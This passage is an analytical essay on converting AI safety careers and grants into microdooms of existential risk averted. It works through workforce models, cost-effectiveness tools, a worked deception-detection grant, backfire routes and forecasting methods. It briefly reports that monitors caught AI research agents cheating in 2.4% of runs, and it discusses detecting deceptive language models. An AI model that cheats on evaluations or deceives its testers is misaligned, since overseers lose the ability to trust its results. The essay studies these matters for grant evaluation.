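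The assumption of smooth returns is least accurate when someone's opinion is split between two extremes. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) points out that a middling probability of humanity achieving a great future may combine some belief that this is almost impossible with some belief that it is very easy. Extra work changes little in either case. The same could hold for AI safety. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 45% chance that alignment is hopeless at any realistic level of effort, a 45% chance that developers will solve it anyway, and a 10% chance that Jurkovic's model is correct. By this person's estimate, the next career averts about 5 microdooms, compared with 49.6 for somebody who fully accepts the model, although both may give the same overall p(doom).

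### How many people share the credit?

The workforce has grown since 2023. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count from September 2025, found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in total. The table shows how this growth changes the logarithmic model's results if Jurkovic's *R* and *N* stay fixed.

| Who counts | People | Average (microdooms) | Next career (microdooms) |
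|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic's workforce | 350 | 291 | 49.6 |
| Technical staff, 2025 | 600 | 185 | 29.0 |
| All staff, 2025 | 1,100 | 111 | 15.8 |
| NunoSempere's upper bound | 10,000 | 16 | 1.7 |

So updating one input cuts the estimate from 49 microdooms to about 16. According to the analysis, the technical workforce is growing 21% a year, and at that rate the value of an extra career halves in under four years.

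The count is rough. A reader who does technical safety work at a university objected that it counts people at AI safety organisations and misses many who do the same work elsewhere, and the analyst agreed. Its figures of 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI also look low. The count may also overcount in places. A member of one policy centre said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff work on the relevant topics, and the technical list has two entries for Apart Research, with 10 and 40 people. The undercount is probably the larger error, in which case 16 microdooms is too high.

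It may be better to divide the field's effect by total work than by headcount. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, divides by all the relevant work, past and future, that people will have done by the time the solution is needed. One person in a field of 1,100 does 1/1,100 of that work only if the field stays the same size and the person stays to the end. If the field has decades to grow, each of this year's newcomers will do a much smaller share.

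It follows that the same work is worth more if advanced AI comes early, because fewer people will have contributed by then. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to compare AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. Their median estimates were

- 0.22 for the probability of early AI relative to late AI
- 1.5 for how well today's researchers can aim their work at it, again relative to late AI
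- 10 for how many times as much work the late problem will receive in total.

The product is 3.3, so work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early AI was much less likely. The probabilities are from 2015 and few people would give them now, but the third factor still applies to anyone who expects AI soon.

Cotton-Barratt's second model covers work that makes the field grow. If a 1% increase in all the work done so far leads to 1% more work at every later date, the right denominator is past work alone, which is far smaller. With the same colleagues' estimates, this reversed the ranking, making the late problem 1.5 times as valuable as the early one. Somebody who trains or inspires other researchers can therefore claim a larger share than somebody who only writes papers, at least while the field is growing exponentially. Cotton-Barratt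 thinks the truth lies between the two models.

### Risk reduction per doubling

The University of Pennsylvania student's career calculator uses cumulative work in this way. The post reports its result in dollars, but microdooms can also be calculated from its inputs: a 0.75% risk, a 5% relative cut in that risk per doubling of cumulative work, 1.7 of the field's 15,000 quality-adjusted years for a new researcher, and a counterfactual share of 30%.

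If each doubling multiplies the risk by 0.95, the risk is proportional to E^(−k), where *E* is total effort and *k* is the number that satisfies 2^(−k) = 0.95. That makes *k* about 0.074. A small increase in effort, of a fraction *s*, lowers the risk by a fraction *ks*, so 1% more effort means 0.074% less risk. (It isn't 0.05%, because the first part of a doubling does more than the last part.) The new researcher averts

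0.0075 × 0.074 × (1.7 / 15,000) × 0.3 = 0.000000019

or about 0.019 microdooms.

The post gives a 5% reduction per doubling, but the student put it at 7% when replying to a reader, which raises the answer to 0.027. Judging by the published dollar figures, the spreadsheet seems to have used 7%. According to the post, a lower starting risk of 0.38% cuts the donation needed to match a career to $2.5 million a year, and a reduction of 3% per doubling then cuts it to $1 million. Going from 7% to 3% would turn $2.5 million into about $1.05 million, while starting from 5% would leave $1.5 million.

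Working backwards from the headline result gives a slightly higher number again, 0.038 microdooms. The student values a career at $13.6 million, which at $4,000 per life saved is 3,400 of the 90 billion lives at stake. Rounding in the published inputs may explain the gap. Either way, the calculator's answer is a few hundredths of a microdoom. It would be between 0.6 and 0.9 microdooms with the 25% starting risk that Samotsvety actually estimated and everything else unchanged.

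The student trusts the reduction per doubling less than any other number, and says that nobody has measured it. It comes from a 2022 forum comment on an earlier estimate of a career's impact, which took a 10% chance that researchers as a group would avert disaster and divided it by the number of researchers. The commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have, proposed spreading the credit over doublings of effort instead, and mentioned 5–10% per doubling as an example.

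Jurkovic's inputs also imply that a doubling removes R ln 2 / ln N, or 1.2 percentage points, of risk. If AI risk is 20%, that is a relative cut of 6%, which falls between the student's two numbers. The two models therefore nearly agree about the effect of a doubling. Their answers differ by a factor of about two thousand mostly because the calculator uses a much lower starting risk and a much smaller share for the newcomer.

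As the field grows, a relative cut per doubling removes less risk each time, because there is less left to remove. An absolute cut per doubling removes the same amount each time, which can't continue indefinitely, and Jurkovic's curve has to stop at *N*.

### From research years to microdooms

The CAIS models of student programmes credit one year of a funded scientist with 84 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), but they do not convert QARYs into reductions in risk. A funder can use a top-down estimate to do this, but must first estimate how many QARYs a typical member of the field produces in a year. If the funded scientist is typical, 84 QARYs equal one field researcher's year.

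In the logarithmic model with 1,100 people, a career averts 15.8 microdooms. Jurkovic doesn't say how long a career lasts. If it lasts ten years, one year averts 1.6 microdooms and one QARY averts 0.019.

In the calculator, one quality-adjusted year averts 0.0075 × 0.074 / 15,000, or 0.037 microdooms, before the counterfactual share. An experienced researcher's year counts as 0.8 of such a year. The scientist therefore averts 0.030 microdooms, and one QARY averts 0.00035. (The 30% for replaceability stays out here, because the CAIS baseline assumes that nobody else would do the work.)

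The undergraduate stipends in the CAIS models cost $50,000 and yield 17 QARYs, which converts to 0.32 microdooms averted on Jurkovic's model and 0.006 on the calculator's. At the example price of $1 million per microdoom, the stipends have to avert 0.05 microdooms to justify their cost. They avert about six times that amount on Jurkovic's model and about an eighth of it on the calculator's.

Changing the assumption that links the units can change the verdict. If a typical member of the field is only a tenth as able as the funded scientist, a field researcher's year equals 8.4 QARYs, and each QARY is worth ten times as much in both models. Even on the calculator's figures, the stipends then avert 0.06 microdooms, which is just enough to pass.

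### What happens when AI systems do the research?

All of these denominators are numbers of people, but AI agents now do some of the same work cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that one of the agents in their experiment on ten alignment failures cost about $4 an hour to run, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour.

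Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a training method for one of seven failures, and the experimenters then implemented the proposals. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

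The comparison favours the agents in several ways, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as direct. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the scores and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents could win easily there. The $4 covers only the fee for running the agent's own model, not the hardware for the training runs. Somebody also has to watch for cheating, which the monitors found in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

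Suppose that an agent's hour is worth as much as a researcher's. One human hour costs as much as 37.5 agent hours, so if funders spent a tenth of the field's wage bill on agents, they would add the equivalent of 4,125 people to the existing 1,100. In the logarithmic model, the field would then remove another 2.7 percentage points of risk, but each person's share would shrink, and the next human career would avert 3.3 microdooms instead of 15.8.

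Agents' future work can lower the estimated effect of a grant made today because, on Cotton-Barratt's argument, the denominator includes all the work done before the solution is needed. If agents contribute the equivalent of 150,000 researcher-years in that time, the calculator's field total rises from 15,000 to 165,000 and the new researcher's effect falls from 0.019 microdooms to less than 0.002.

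That calculation treats agents and people as interchangeable. Chen and colleagues instead suggest a division of labour in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find.

Suppose that half the benefit of a doubling comes from searching for methods and half from deciding what to measure, that 550 people work on each, and that the 4,125 extra workers can only search. One more person searching then averts 1.9 microdooms, while one more person deciding what to measure averts 15.8, the same as before the agents arrived. On these invented numbers, a funder choosing between applications for a new training method and a better test of deception would value the test eight times as highly.

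## How is one project's effect built up step by step, and what if it backfires?

In a bottom-up estimate, the funder lists the steps between a project and a change in existential risk, guesses a probability or size for each, and multiplies them. This can distinguish between projects with the same staff and budget, whereas a top-down estimate gives them the same effect unless the funder adjusts it by hand. The list has to include any ways the project could raise the risk, because leaving them out means assuming that it can't.

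### Four steps from a project to a change in risk

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, built this kind of estimate into a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that it released in 2023. The model covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For a project on existential risk, the user supplies

- *p*, the chance that the project has any effect on the risk
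- *g*, the chance that the effect is good, if there is one
- *b*, the fall in risk if the effect is good
- *h*, the rise in risk if the effect is bad.

The expected reduction in risk is then

net risk averted = p × [g × b − (1 − g) × h]

The model then converts this into years of healthy human life per $1,000, so users can compare a safety project with malaria nets or better conditions for hens. A funder who wants the result in microdooms can stop before that step.

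The model comes with default values for several imaginary projects, including a small one on AI misalignment and a "megaproject" costing $8 billion to $20 billion.

| | Small project | Megaproject |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no effect | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Chance that an effect is good | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of lowering the risk | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Chance of raising the risk | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Size of a rise, compared with the fall a success would bring | 30% | 30% |

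If the small project works, it lowers the risk by *b*, which is between 1 and 55 microdooms. The formula reduces to 0.036 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) × *b*, or 0.022 × *b*, so the project averts between 0.022 and 1.2 microdooms in expectation. At the example price of $1 million per microdoom, a funder should pay between $22,000 and $1.2 million for it.

That calculation treats the range as an absolute reduction in risk, which may be a mistake. The model's text describes projects as reducing "absolute existential risk by a factor", which could mean either an absolute or a proportional reduction. Rethink Priorities says in its overview that it measures effects as proportional reductions in yearly risk. If the small project's range is also proportional, and the starting risk is 10%, the project averts a tenth of the amounts above.

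Rethink Priorities had hoped to base the default values on the best evidence and expert opinion, but its staff couldn't agree on them, and they advised users to put very little trust in the defaults. One reader noticed that under these defaults the megaproject is more likely than the small project to achieve nothing, which is odd for something that costs billions. The modellers agreed that this should probably change.

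Another reader thought that $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. The modellers replied that money helps only if the technical problem is neither too hard to solve nor so easy that developers would solve it anyway, and that even then somebody has to get the solution adopted. They conceded that a few billion dollars would probably have an effect, but they paired this higher chance of an effect with a lower chance that the effect is good, so the project doesn't necessarily look better.

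### What does the megaproject cost per basis point?

NunoSempere reports that the model's defaults imply a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. The conversion is wrong, because an absolute reduction of 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The published figures come from dividing the budget by 5,000 instead of 60, perhaps because somebody rounded 0.6% to 0.5% and then entered it as 0.5.

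If the relative reduction were 0.6%, each basis point would cost even more. A starting risk of 10% would fall by 6 basis points, at a cost of $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion each.

The 0.6% figure comes from a forum discussion of the model. A commenter asked whether the megaproject's 3% was an absolute reduction in percentage points, and was told that 3% was the chance of success and that several more multipliers brought the reduction to about 0.6% over the next century. It remains unclear whether the 0.6% is an absolute reduction in percentage points.

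The absolute reading is hard to believe under the default values. The megaproject has a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk, so for the expected reduction to be 0.6 percentage points, a successful project would have to lower the risk by about 32 percentage points. That is nearly twice Ord's estimate of the total risk from all causes. Rethink Priorities also thought it implausible that any single project, even a billion-dollar one, would remove a significant portion of the risk from any given threat. The relative reading has a similar problem, because a successful project would have to remove about 32% of the risk.

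One of the model's project descriptions, quoted in the discussion without the project's name, gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.001 to 0.05 if the project succeeds. If this describes the megaproject and the reduction is absolute, the expected reduction at the top of the range is about 8 basis points after subtracting the harm from backfires. Each basis point would then cost at least about $1 billion. The figure of $133 million to $333 million per basis point correctly converts an absolute reduction of 0.6%, but it is probably too low for the megaproject.

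### Why 150,000 simulation runs could not settle the sign

Rethink Priorities calculates the value of a project by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run randomly draws the inputs and whether the project works, backfires or does nothing. It also draws whether humanity goes extinct in the coming decades and, if not, how long it lasts. The model averages 150,000 runs. When users extend the horizon far beyond the default of 1,000 years, this average swings between positive and negative from one simulation to the next, and it settles only after billions of runs.

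In nearly every run the project makes no difference, because humanity survives with or without it, or goes extinct either way. For example, a project that has the megaproject's probabilities and lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points if it works would prevent extinction in about 20 of 150,000 runs and cause it in two or three.

Some of these runs matter far more than others, so the two or three with a backfire can outweigh the other twenty. The model assumes that humanity eventually spreads through space at a constant speed in all directions, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. A civilisation that expands for ten times as long reaches about a thousand times as many stars. If the longest-lived civilisation falls in a run with a backfire, that run alone can make the whole average negative.

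Such runs are much rarer for the small project. If a success averts 7.4 microdooms, the geometric mean of its range, the project prevents an extinction in about 1 in 5 million runs and causes an extinction in about 1 in 42 million, so a set of 150,000 runs will usually contain neither.

The formula gives the sign of the change in probability without simulation. With the default values, the change is positive because a 70% chance of a gain outweighs a 30% chance of a harm less than a third as large. Running the simulation billions of times gives a steadier average for the same inputs, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the 70% figure is right.

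The simulation also draws each input independently of the others. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would colonise space quickly, their expected value might be massively negative. This can happen even to a project that averts microdooms. Suppose that

- a backfire raises the risk by as much as a success lowers it
- half of all possible futures are 1,000 times as valuable as the other half
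- all the backfires happen in the valuable half.

If 70% of the project's effects are good overall, and all the harmful ones fall in the half of scenarios where the future would be more valuable, then only 40% of its effects in that half are good, compared with 100% in the ordinary half. The project lowers the probability of extinction on balance, but it also lowers the expected value of the future, because extinction would destroy more value in the scenarios where the project does harm.

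### A tool grant worked through

Suppose an applicant asks for $150,000 to build software that tests language models for deception. At $1 million per microdoom, the grant has to avert 0.15 microdooms. The funder could break its effect into six steps, here with invented figures:

1. *Risk at stake.* A deceptive model from one of the leading developers causes an existential catastrophe with a probability of one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms.
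2. *Completion.* The applicant finishes a tool that works.
3. *Adoption.* The developer in question runs it on new models before release.
4. *Counterfactual share.* Nobody else would have supplied an equally good tool.
5. *Detection.* The tool catches the fatal behaviour when every other check has missed it.
6. *Response.* The developer repairs the model or holds it back, and this prevents the catastrophe.

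Each probability must be conditional on the steps before it. For example, the probability of a response applies only to developers who have already adopted the tool and seen a bad result. In the table, the second estimate changes only the probabilities of adoption and detection.

| Step | First estimate | Microdooms left | Second estimate | Microdooms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at stake | – | 10,000 | – | 10,000 |
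| Completion | 60% | 6,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Adoption | 10% | 600 | 3% | 180 |
| Counterfactual share | 40% | 240 | 40% | 72 |
| Detection | 2% | 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.36 |
| Response | 20% | 0.96 | 20% | 0.072 |

Under the first estimate, the grant costs about $16 million per basis point, which is six times better than the bar requires. Under the second, it costs $208 million per basis point and misses the bar. A more hopeful funder might choose 30% for adoption and 8% for detection, which gives 11.5 microdooms, or $1.3 million per basis point. The evidence on whether developers use outside work is too weak to rule out any of these adoption figures. Detection is even harder to estimate because it depends on how a future model fails.

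The grant would pay for roughly one year of a researcher's time, so the funder can compare the result with the top-down estimates for such a year. With a field of 1,100 people and ten-year careers, that year is worth 1.6 microdooms in Jurkovic's logarithmic model and about 0.03 in the Pennsylvania student's calculator. The first two estimates for the tool both fall between these figures, which is only mildly reassuring because the figures differ by a factor of about 50.

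Using an average in place of a conditional probability is an easy mistake to make. Suppose the fatal model is equally likely to come from either of two developers. The careful one has an 18% chance of adopting the tool and a 36% chance of acting on a bad result, while the careless one has chances of 2% and 4%. The averages are 10% and 20%, as in the first estimate, and multiplying them gives 2%. But the developer that adopts the tool will usually be the careful one, so the correct combined figure is 3.3%, and the grant averts 1.6 microdooms instead of 0.96. If the careless developer accounts for 80% of the risk, the combined figure drops to 1.4% and the grant averts 0.65 microdooms.

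The result also depends on which steps are included. Adding a seventh, such as a 50% chance that the developer's staff interpret the results correctly, halves the answer, even if the guess for response already allowed for misreadings. The list also follows only one path. Other researchers might use the software to compare training methods, and the table leaves out any benefit from that.

### Three ways the tool could raise the risk

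*Faster commercial use.* A developer that can find deceptive behaviour can also fix it sooner, and customers will pay more for a model they trust. The tool may therefore speed up the release of more powerful models, before anybody knows how to control them. Hendrycks has warned more generally that safety and general capabilities are often hard to separate. Suppose that adopting the tool raises total AI risk, which stands at 10%, by one part in 5,000, or 20 microdooms. There is a 2.4% chance that the applicant finishes the tool, the developer adopts it and nobody else would have supplied one, so the expected harm is 0.48 microdooms.

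The tool may give false assurance by passing a deceptive model. This does no damage if the developer would have released the model anyway, but a clean result could persuade managers to drop a slower check that would have caught the problem. Suppose that in one in 1,000 of the cases that make up the risk at stake, managers drop the slower check and a catastrophe follows that it would have prevented. The harm is then 10 microdooms if the developer adopts the tool because of the grant, and 0.24 microdooms in expectation.

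*Crowding out* occurs because the applicant's engineers would otherwise have done something else, and the developer's testing team has to spend time on the new software. If the displaced work would have averted 0.10 microdooms, the funder should subtract that too. Unlike the other two harms, this one occurs even if the engineers never finish the tool.

| Effect of the grant | Microdooms |
|---|---|
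| Detection and response | 0.96 averted |
| Faster commercial use | 0.48 caused |
| False assurance | 0.24 caused |
| Crowding out | 0.10 caused |
| Net effect | 0.14 averted |

The grant now falls just short of the 0.15 it needs. But the net figure is the difference between a much larger gain (0.96) and a much larger harm (0.82), so a small error in either changes it a lot. If the true gain is 15% lower, the grant does slightly more harm than good. If the true harm is a quarter lower, the net effect more than doubles.

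Another project might also avert 0.14 microdooms net, but with no possible harm, so making it safer couldn't improve it. The tool grant might become a very good one if the applicant agreed, for example, to publish how often the tool misses deception, which would make a clean result less persuasive. A funder who recorded only net effects would rank the two projects equally and miss this opportunity.

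The two grants also differ for a funder who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If the funder weights each microdoom caused 1.5 times as heavily as one averted, the tool grant scores 0.96 − 1.23, or −0.27, while the harmless project still scores 0.14.

### Is the harm small, or already done?

Many published models leave out harm. Michael Dickens, who helped build the Rethink Priorities model, told the Pennsylvania student that the biggest thing missing from the career calculator was the possibility that safety research is net harmful. The student suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of safety staff lowers AI risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected benefit would then be 80% of the original estimate.

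Dickens wasn't sure about that. He thought people probably shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they could explain why past safety work had been harmful and how they would avoid repeating the harm. He considered building such a theory more important than adjusting a model's inputs. This seems right for grants too. Cutting the estimated effect of every safety project by 20% leaves their ranking unchanged, but a funder could use a theory of how the harm happens to decide which projects to avoid.

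NunoSempere gives a possible example of past harm. People from the rationality community, an online movement that took up AI risk early, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators. The benchmark excludes such harm on the grounds that technical work is "relatively harmless".

One way to justify this is to fund only work that seems robustly good. NunoSempere suggests interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, as research with little potential for harm. NunoSempere accepts that choosing it doesn't prevent the harm that comes from drawing attention to AI, but argues that attracting a few more people does no further damage because so many already know how powerful AI could become. The remaining option is to accept that some grants will do more harm than good.

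The argument that the harm is already done is sound, but only for one route to harm. A funder needs to know the marginal effect of the next grant, and no decision made today can undo the founding of a company. But a tool that speeds up releases or gives false assurance does its damage after the funder pays for it, however well known AI is by then. For such routes, the argument depends on the claim that technical work is relatively harmless, which is a single judgement about very different projects. A mathematical paper that no company will ever use is about as harmless as research can be, but it may not reduce existential risk either.

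### Could safety work do harm by succeeding?

In all the routes so far, the harm is a side effect. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that under certain assumptions safety measures are dangerous even when they work as intended. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

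Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
- If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

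It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible, and they ask defenders of AI safety which premise they would reject. They sort the answers into three groups. Optimists deny that a failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Holists object to looking only at the first failure, because people may learn from it or the benefits of AI may outweigh it.

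Cappelen and colleagues disagree with the optimists. They point out that safety depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, and that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve with every improvement, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Using AI to improve safety doesn't necessarily help, because the same abilities can also cause harm. Even if safety and the ability to cause harm stay evenly matched on average, the ability to cause harm will sometimes be ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the more powerful the systems will be.

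These are good reasons to doubt that AI will never fail, but weaker reasons to think it is certain to fail catastrophically. A funder who puts the probability below 100% can't take the conclusion for granted. The argument is still useful, because a similar one can hold without certainty. Suppose AI goes through an early period, when a failure would kill thousands of people, and a later one, when a failure would end humanity. Suppose also that an early failure would frighten governments into action and cut the later risk from 10% to 2%.

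| | Chance of early failure | Later risk without an early failure | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 50% | 10% | 6.0% |
| Modest measure | 10% | 8% | 7.4% |
| Strong measure | 10% | 5% | 4.7% |

The modest measure prevents most early failures and makes later systems somewhat safer, but it raises existential risk by 140 basis points because it removes the warning that would have led people to act. The strong measure prevents just as many early failures but lowers existential risk because it makes later systems safer than the modest measure does. The modest measure may still be worth having because it saves thousands of people, a benefit the existential risk figure doesn't include.

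For the tool grant, it therefore matters which failures the software would catch. If it detects only the clumsy deception of present models, developers will fix that and go on to build more powerful systems, which may deceive in ways the tool can't detect. If it keeps working on much more capable models, it resembles the strong measure. A funder could ask the applicant to test the tool on models of several sizes, and pay less if its detection rate falls as the models become more capable.

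## Can forecasters or experiments supply the missing number?

If the applicant tests the deception tool on models of several sizes, the funder can measure the chance of detection instead of guessing it, at least for models that already exist. No experiment can measure the last number in the calculation, how far the grant lowers existential risk. A randomised trial would need many copies of the world, some with the grant and some without it, and NunoSempere points out that nobody can create them.

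Even if we could experiment on copies of the world, detecting a fall of one microdoom from a risk of 10% would take about 1.4 trillion worlds in each group by the usual statistical standards. We can observe only one. If the century passes without a catastrophe, that won't show that the grant reduced the risk, because someone who put the risk at 10% would have expected the same outcome without it.

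### What trials can measure

A trial can still measure steps that come before a catastrophe. Researchers could plant deceptive behaviour in 200 models, give the applicant's software to the testers of 100 randomly chosen models, and count how many models each group catches. If testers catch 60 with the software and 40 without it, the software raises the detection rate by about 20 percentage points. This result would apply to planted deception, which may be easier to find than deception that a model learned in training.

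For policy work, NunoSempere suggests checking whether legislators pass laws meant to reduce existential risk, and comparing lobbying across places and years. But most projects on existential risk offer very few cases. Fellowships are more promising because they admit a new group every year. They also allow a natural experiment, in which two comparable groups arise without a researcher assigning anyone. NunoSempere suggests comparing the fellows just above the bar for acceptance with the applicants just below it.

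Suppose that each year a programme accepts ten applicants who only just pass and rejects ten who only just fail. After five years there are 50 people in each group. Three years after applying, 30 of the accepted and 20 of the rejected do safety research. So about 10 of the 30 would not be there without the programme, and the counterfactual share is a third. (The Pennsylvania student's career calculator had to guess this number, at 30%.)

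But with 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 to 39 percentage points. With a single year's applicants, it would run from −23 to 63. The programme could widen the band to include more people, but then the accepted group would have been stronger from the start. The comparison also applies only to borderline applicants. The best applicants may have been certain to enter the field anyway, or may gain far more from good mentors.

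Trials also double-count shared work. If a paper needs one grant for a salary and another for computing time, a perfect trial of either grant would show that it caused the whole paper, so the two funders would together claim two papers. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. In this example, it gives each funder credit for half the paper. NunoSempere calls calculating it for existential risk "even more impossible" than running a trial, because it requires knowing the outcome under many different combinations of contributors.

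### Asking forecasters about the rest

Since trials stop at research results and their use, a funder might ask forecasters about the remaining step. A conditional forecast is a probability for one event on the supposition that another happens. Write *R* for a research result, such as a reliable test for deception by 2029, and *C* for an existential catastrophe. Then

risk averted = [P(R with grant) − P(R without grant)] × [P(C without R) − P(C with R)]

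Suppose the grant raises the chance of the result from 10% to 15%, and forecasters put existential risk at 10.0% without the result and 9.9% with it. The grant then averts 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 50 microdooms, which would justify paying $50 million at the example price of $1 million per microdoom. But a small grant will rarely raise the chance of an important result by 5 percentage points. If it raises the chance by 0.05 percentage points, it averts 0.5 microdooms.

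The method has two advantages. The first bracket concerns an event that either happens by 2029 or doesn't, so the funder can later score the forecasts. The second contains a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, or 1,000 microdooms. That is small, but it is 2,000 times the 0.5 microdooms that forecasters would have to judge if the funder asked them directly about the small grant. But the formula assumes that the grant affects risk only through the result, so the funder has to estimate any backfire separately.

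### What a result causes and what it reveals

The second bracket should contain only the change in risk that the result *causes*. But forecasters who are asked to suppose the result has arrived will also consider what its arrival *reveals*. For example, a reliable test for deception by 2029 would suggest that alignment was easy all along, in which case the risk was already low before the test existed.

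This can swamp the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the result has no effect on risk at all.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of the result | 60% | 10% |
| Existential risk, with or without the result | 2% | 18% |

If the result arrives, there is a 6 in 7 chance that alignment is easy, and a sensible forecaster puts the risk at 4.3%. If it doesn't arrive, the forecaster puts the risk at 13.1%. The difference is 8.8 percentage points, so by the formula a grant that makes the result 5 percentage points more likely averts 4,400 microdooms, when it actually averts none. If the result really lowered risk by 0.1 percentage points in both columns, the formula's estimate would be 89 times the true effect.

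The error can also go in the opposite direction. Developers might build a good test for deception only after deceptive models had become a serious problem. The test's arrival would then be evidence of higher risk, even if the test itself only reduced risk.

The blogger Dynomight explains the general problem in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Futarchy is a proposal to make decisions using conditional betting markets, in which people bet on an outcome and get their money back if the decision goes the other way. These bets estimate P(A|B), the chance of *A* when one observes *B*, but a funder needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of *A* when somebody brings *B* about. The two can differ greatly. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in any year as people with low levels, but trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk a little at most, because people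 with high levels also tend to be thinner, richer and less likely to smoke.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gave a political example of this problem in 2015, in which one hidden fact affected both who would win an election and whether the country would suffer a nuclear attack. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* argues that the problem remains even when the condition does cause the outcome. A research result can both lower the risk and reveal that the risk was already low, and a forecast conditional on that result combines the two effects.

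Market prices become less reliable when a funder promises to follow them. Suppose a funder will make a grant only if bettors put its chance of success above 50%, and cancels all bets otherwise. A bettor who thinks the chance is 40% should still pay more than 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the grant succeeds, because the bet will count only if other people have found reasons for optimism. The price then overstates the chance of success that bettors believe in. Dynomight also gives a case in which the worse of two options gets the higher price.

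The economist Robin Hanson replied that prices settle on whichever version of the conditional probability wins bets, and that decision-makers should use the same version. This is unconvincing for grants. In the table above, a bettor who says 4.3% will win money from anyone who says 9.9%, because bets pay out on what happens. But a funder who relied on the 4.3% would spend millions on a result that changes nothing.

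A funder can fix the first bracket by choosing at random among applications of similar quality and counting only the forecasts about those applications, because winning a lottery reveals nothing about the applicant. The funder can't randomize whether a research result exists, so the second bracket depends on how the question is worded. The funder could ask how risk would change if a stranger handed every developer the finished method tomorrow. It could also ask for the risk with and without the result, first supposing that alignment is easy and then that it is hard. In the example, this second approach recovers the true 0.1 points, but it works only for hidden causes that somebody has thought to name.

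#### Evidence from conditional trees

Real forecasts show the same mixture. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The interviewers asked which events would most change each person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then made careful conditional forecasts on a selection of these questions. The study didn't restrict the links between the events and extinction to causal ones.

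One question was whether the world would reach 2070 without an AI system that is both generally capable and apparently aligned. To a funder of alignment research, this looks like the outcome to prevent. Assuming it happened, the experts multiplied their estimate of extinction risk by 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought a world without aligned advanced AI would most probably have no advanced AI at all.

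Putting the group averages into the formula gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. The experts put the initial risk at 16.8% and the chance of the event at 46%, while the superforecasters put them at 0.25% and 34%. A project that made aligned advanced AI one percentage point more likely would avert about 1,600 microdooms on the experts' numbers but cause about 8 on the superforecasters'. This clearly doesn't mean that the superforecasters think alignment research is harmful.

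The study is more useful for showing which events people would learn from. It scores each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove. The question about aligned AI scored highest with the experts, at 14.7%. The superforecasters' top question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. A question on whether "superalignment", meaning the alignment of AI far more capable than people, would succeed scored just 0.28% with the superforecasters.

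These averages depend on very few people. The superforecasters' second-ranked question was about AI systems shutting many people out of things like voting or their bank accounts. It ranked that high because of one person, who thought the event very unlikely but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

### Do forecasters agree on the risk itself?

The conversion also needs a starting level of risk, and the largest attempt to get one from forecasters ended in disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of what other participants would say, because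 forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for accuracy until then.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. For extinction from all causes, the medians were 1% and 6%. Few people changed their minds.

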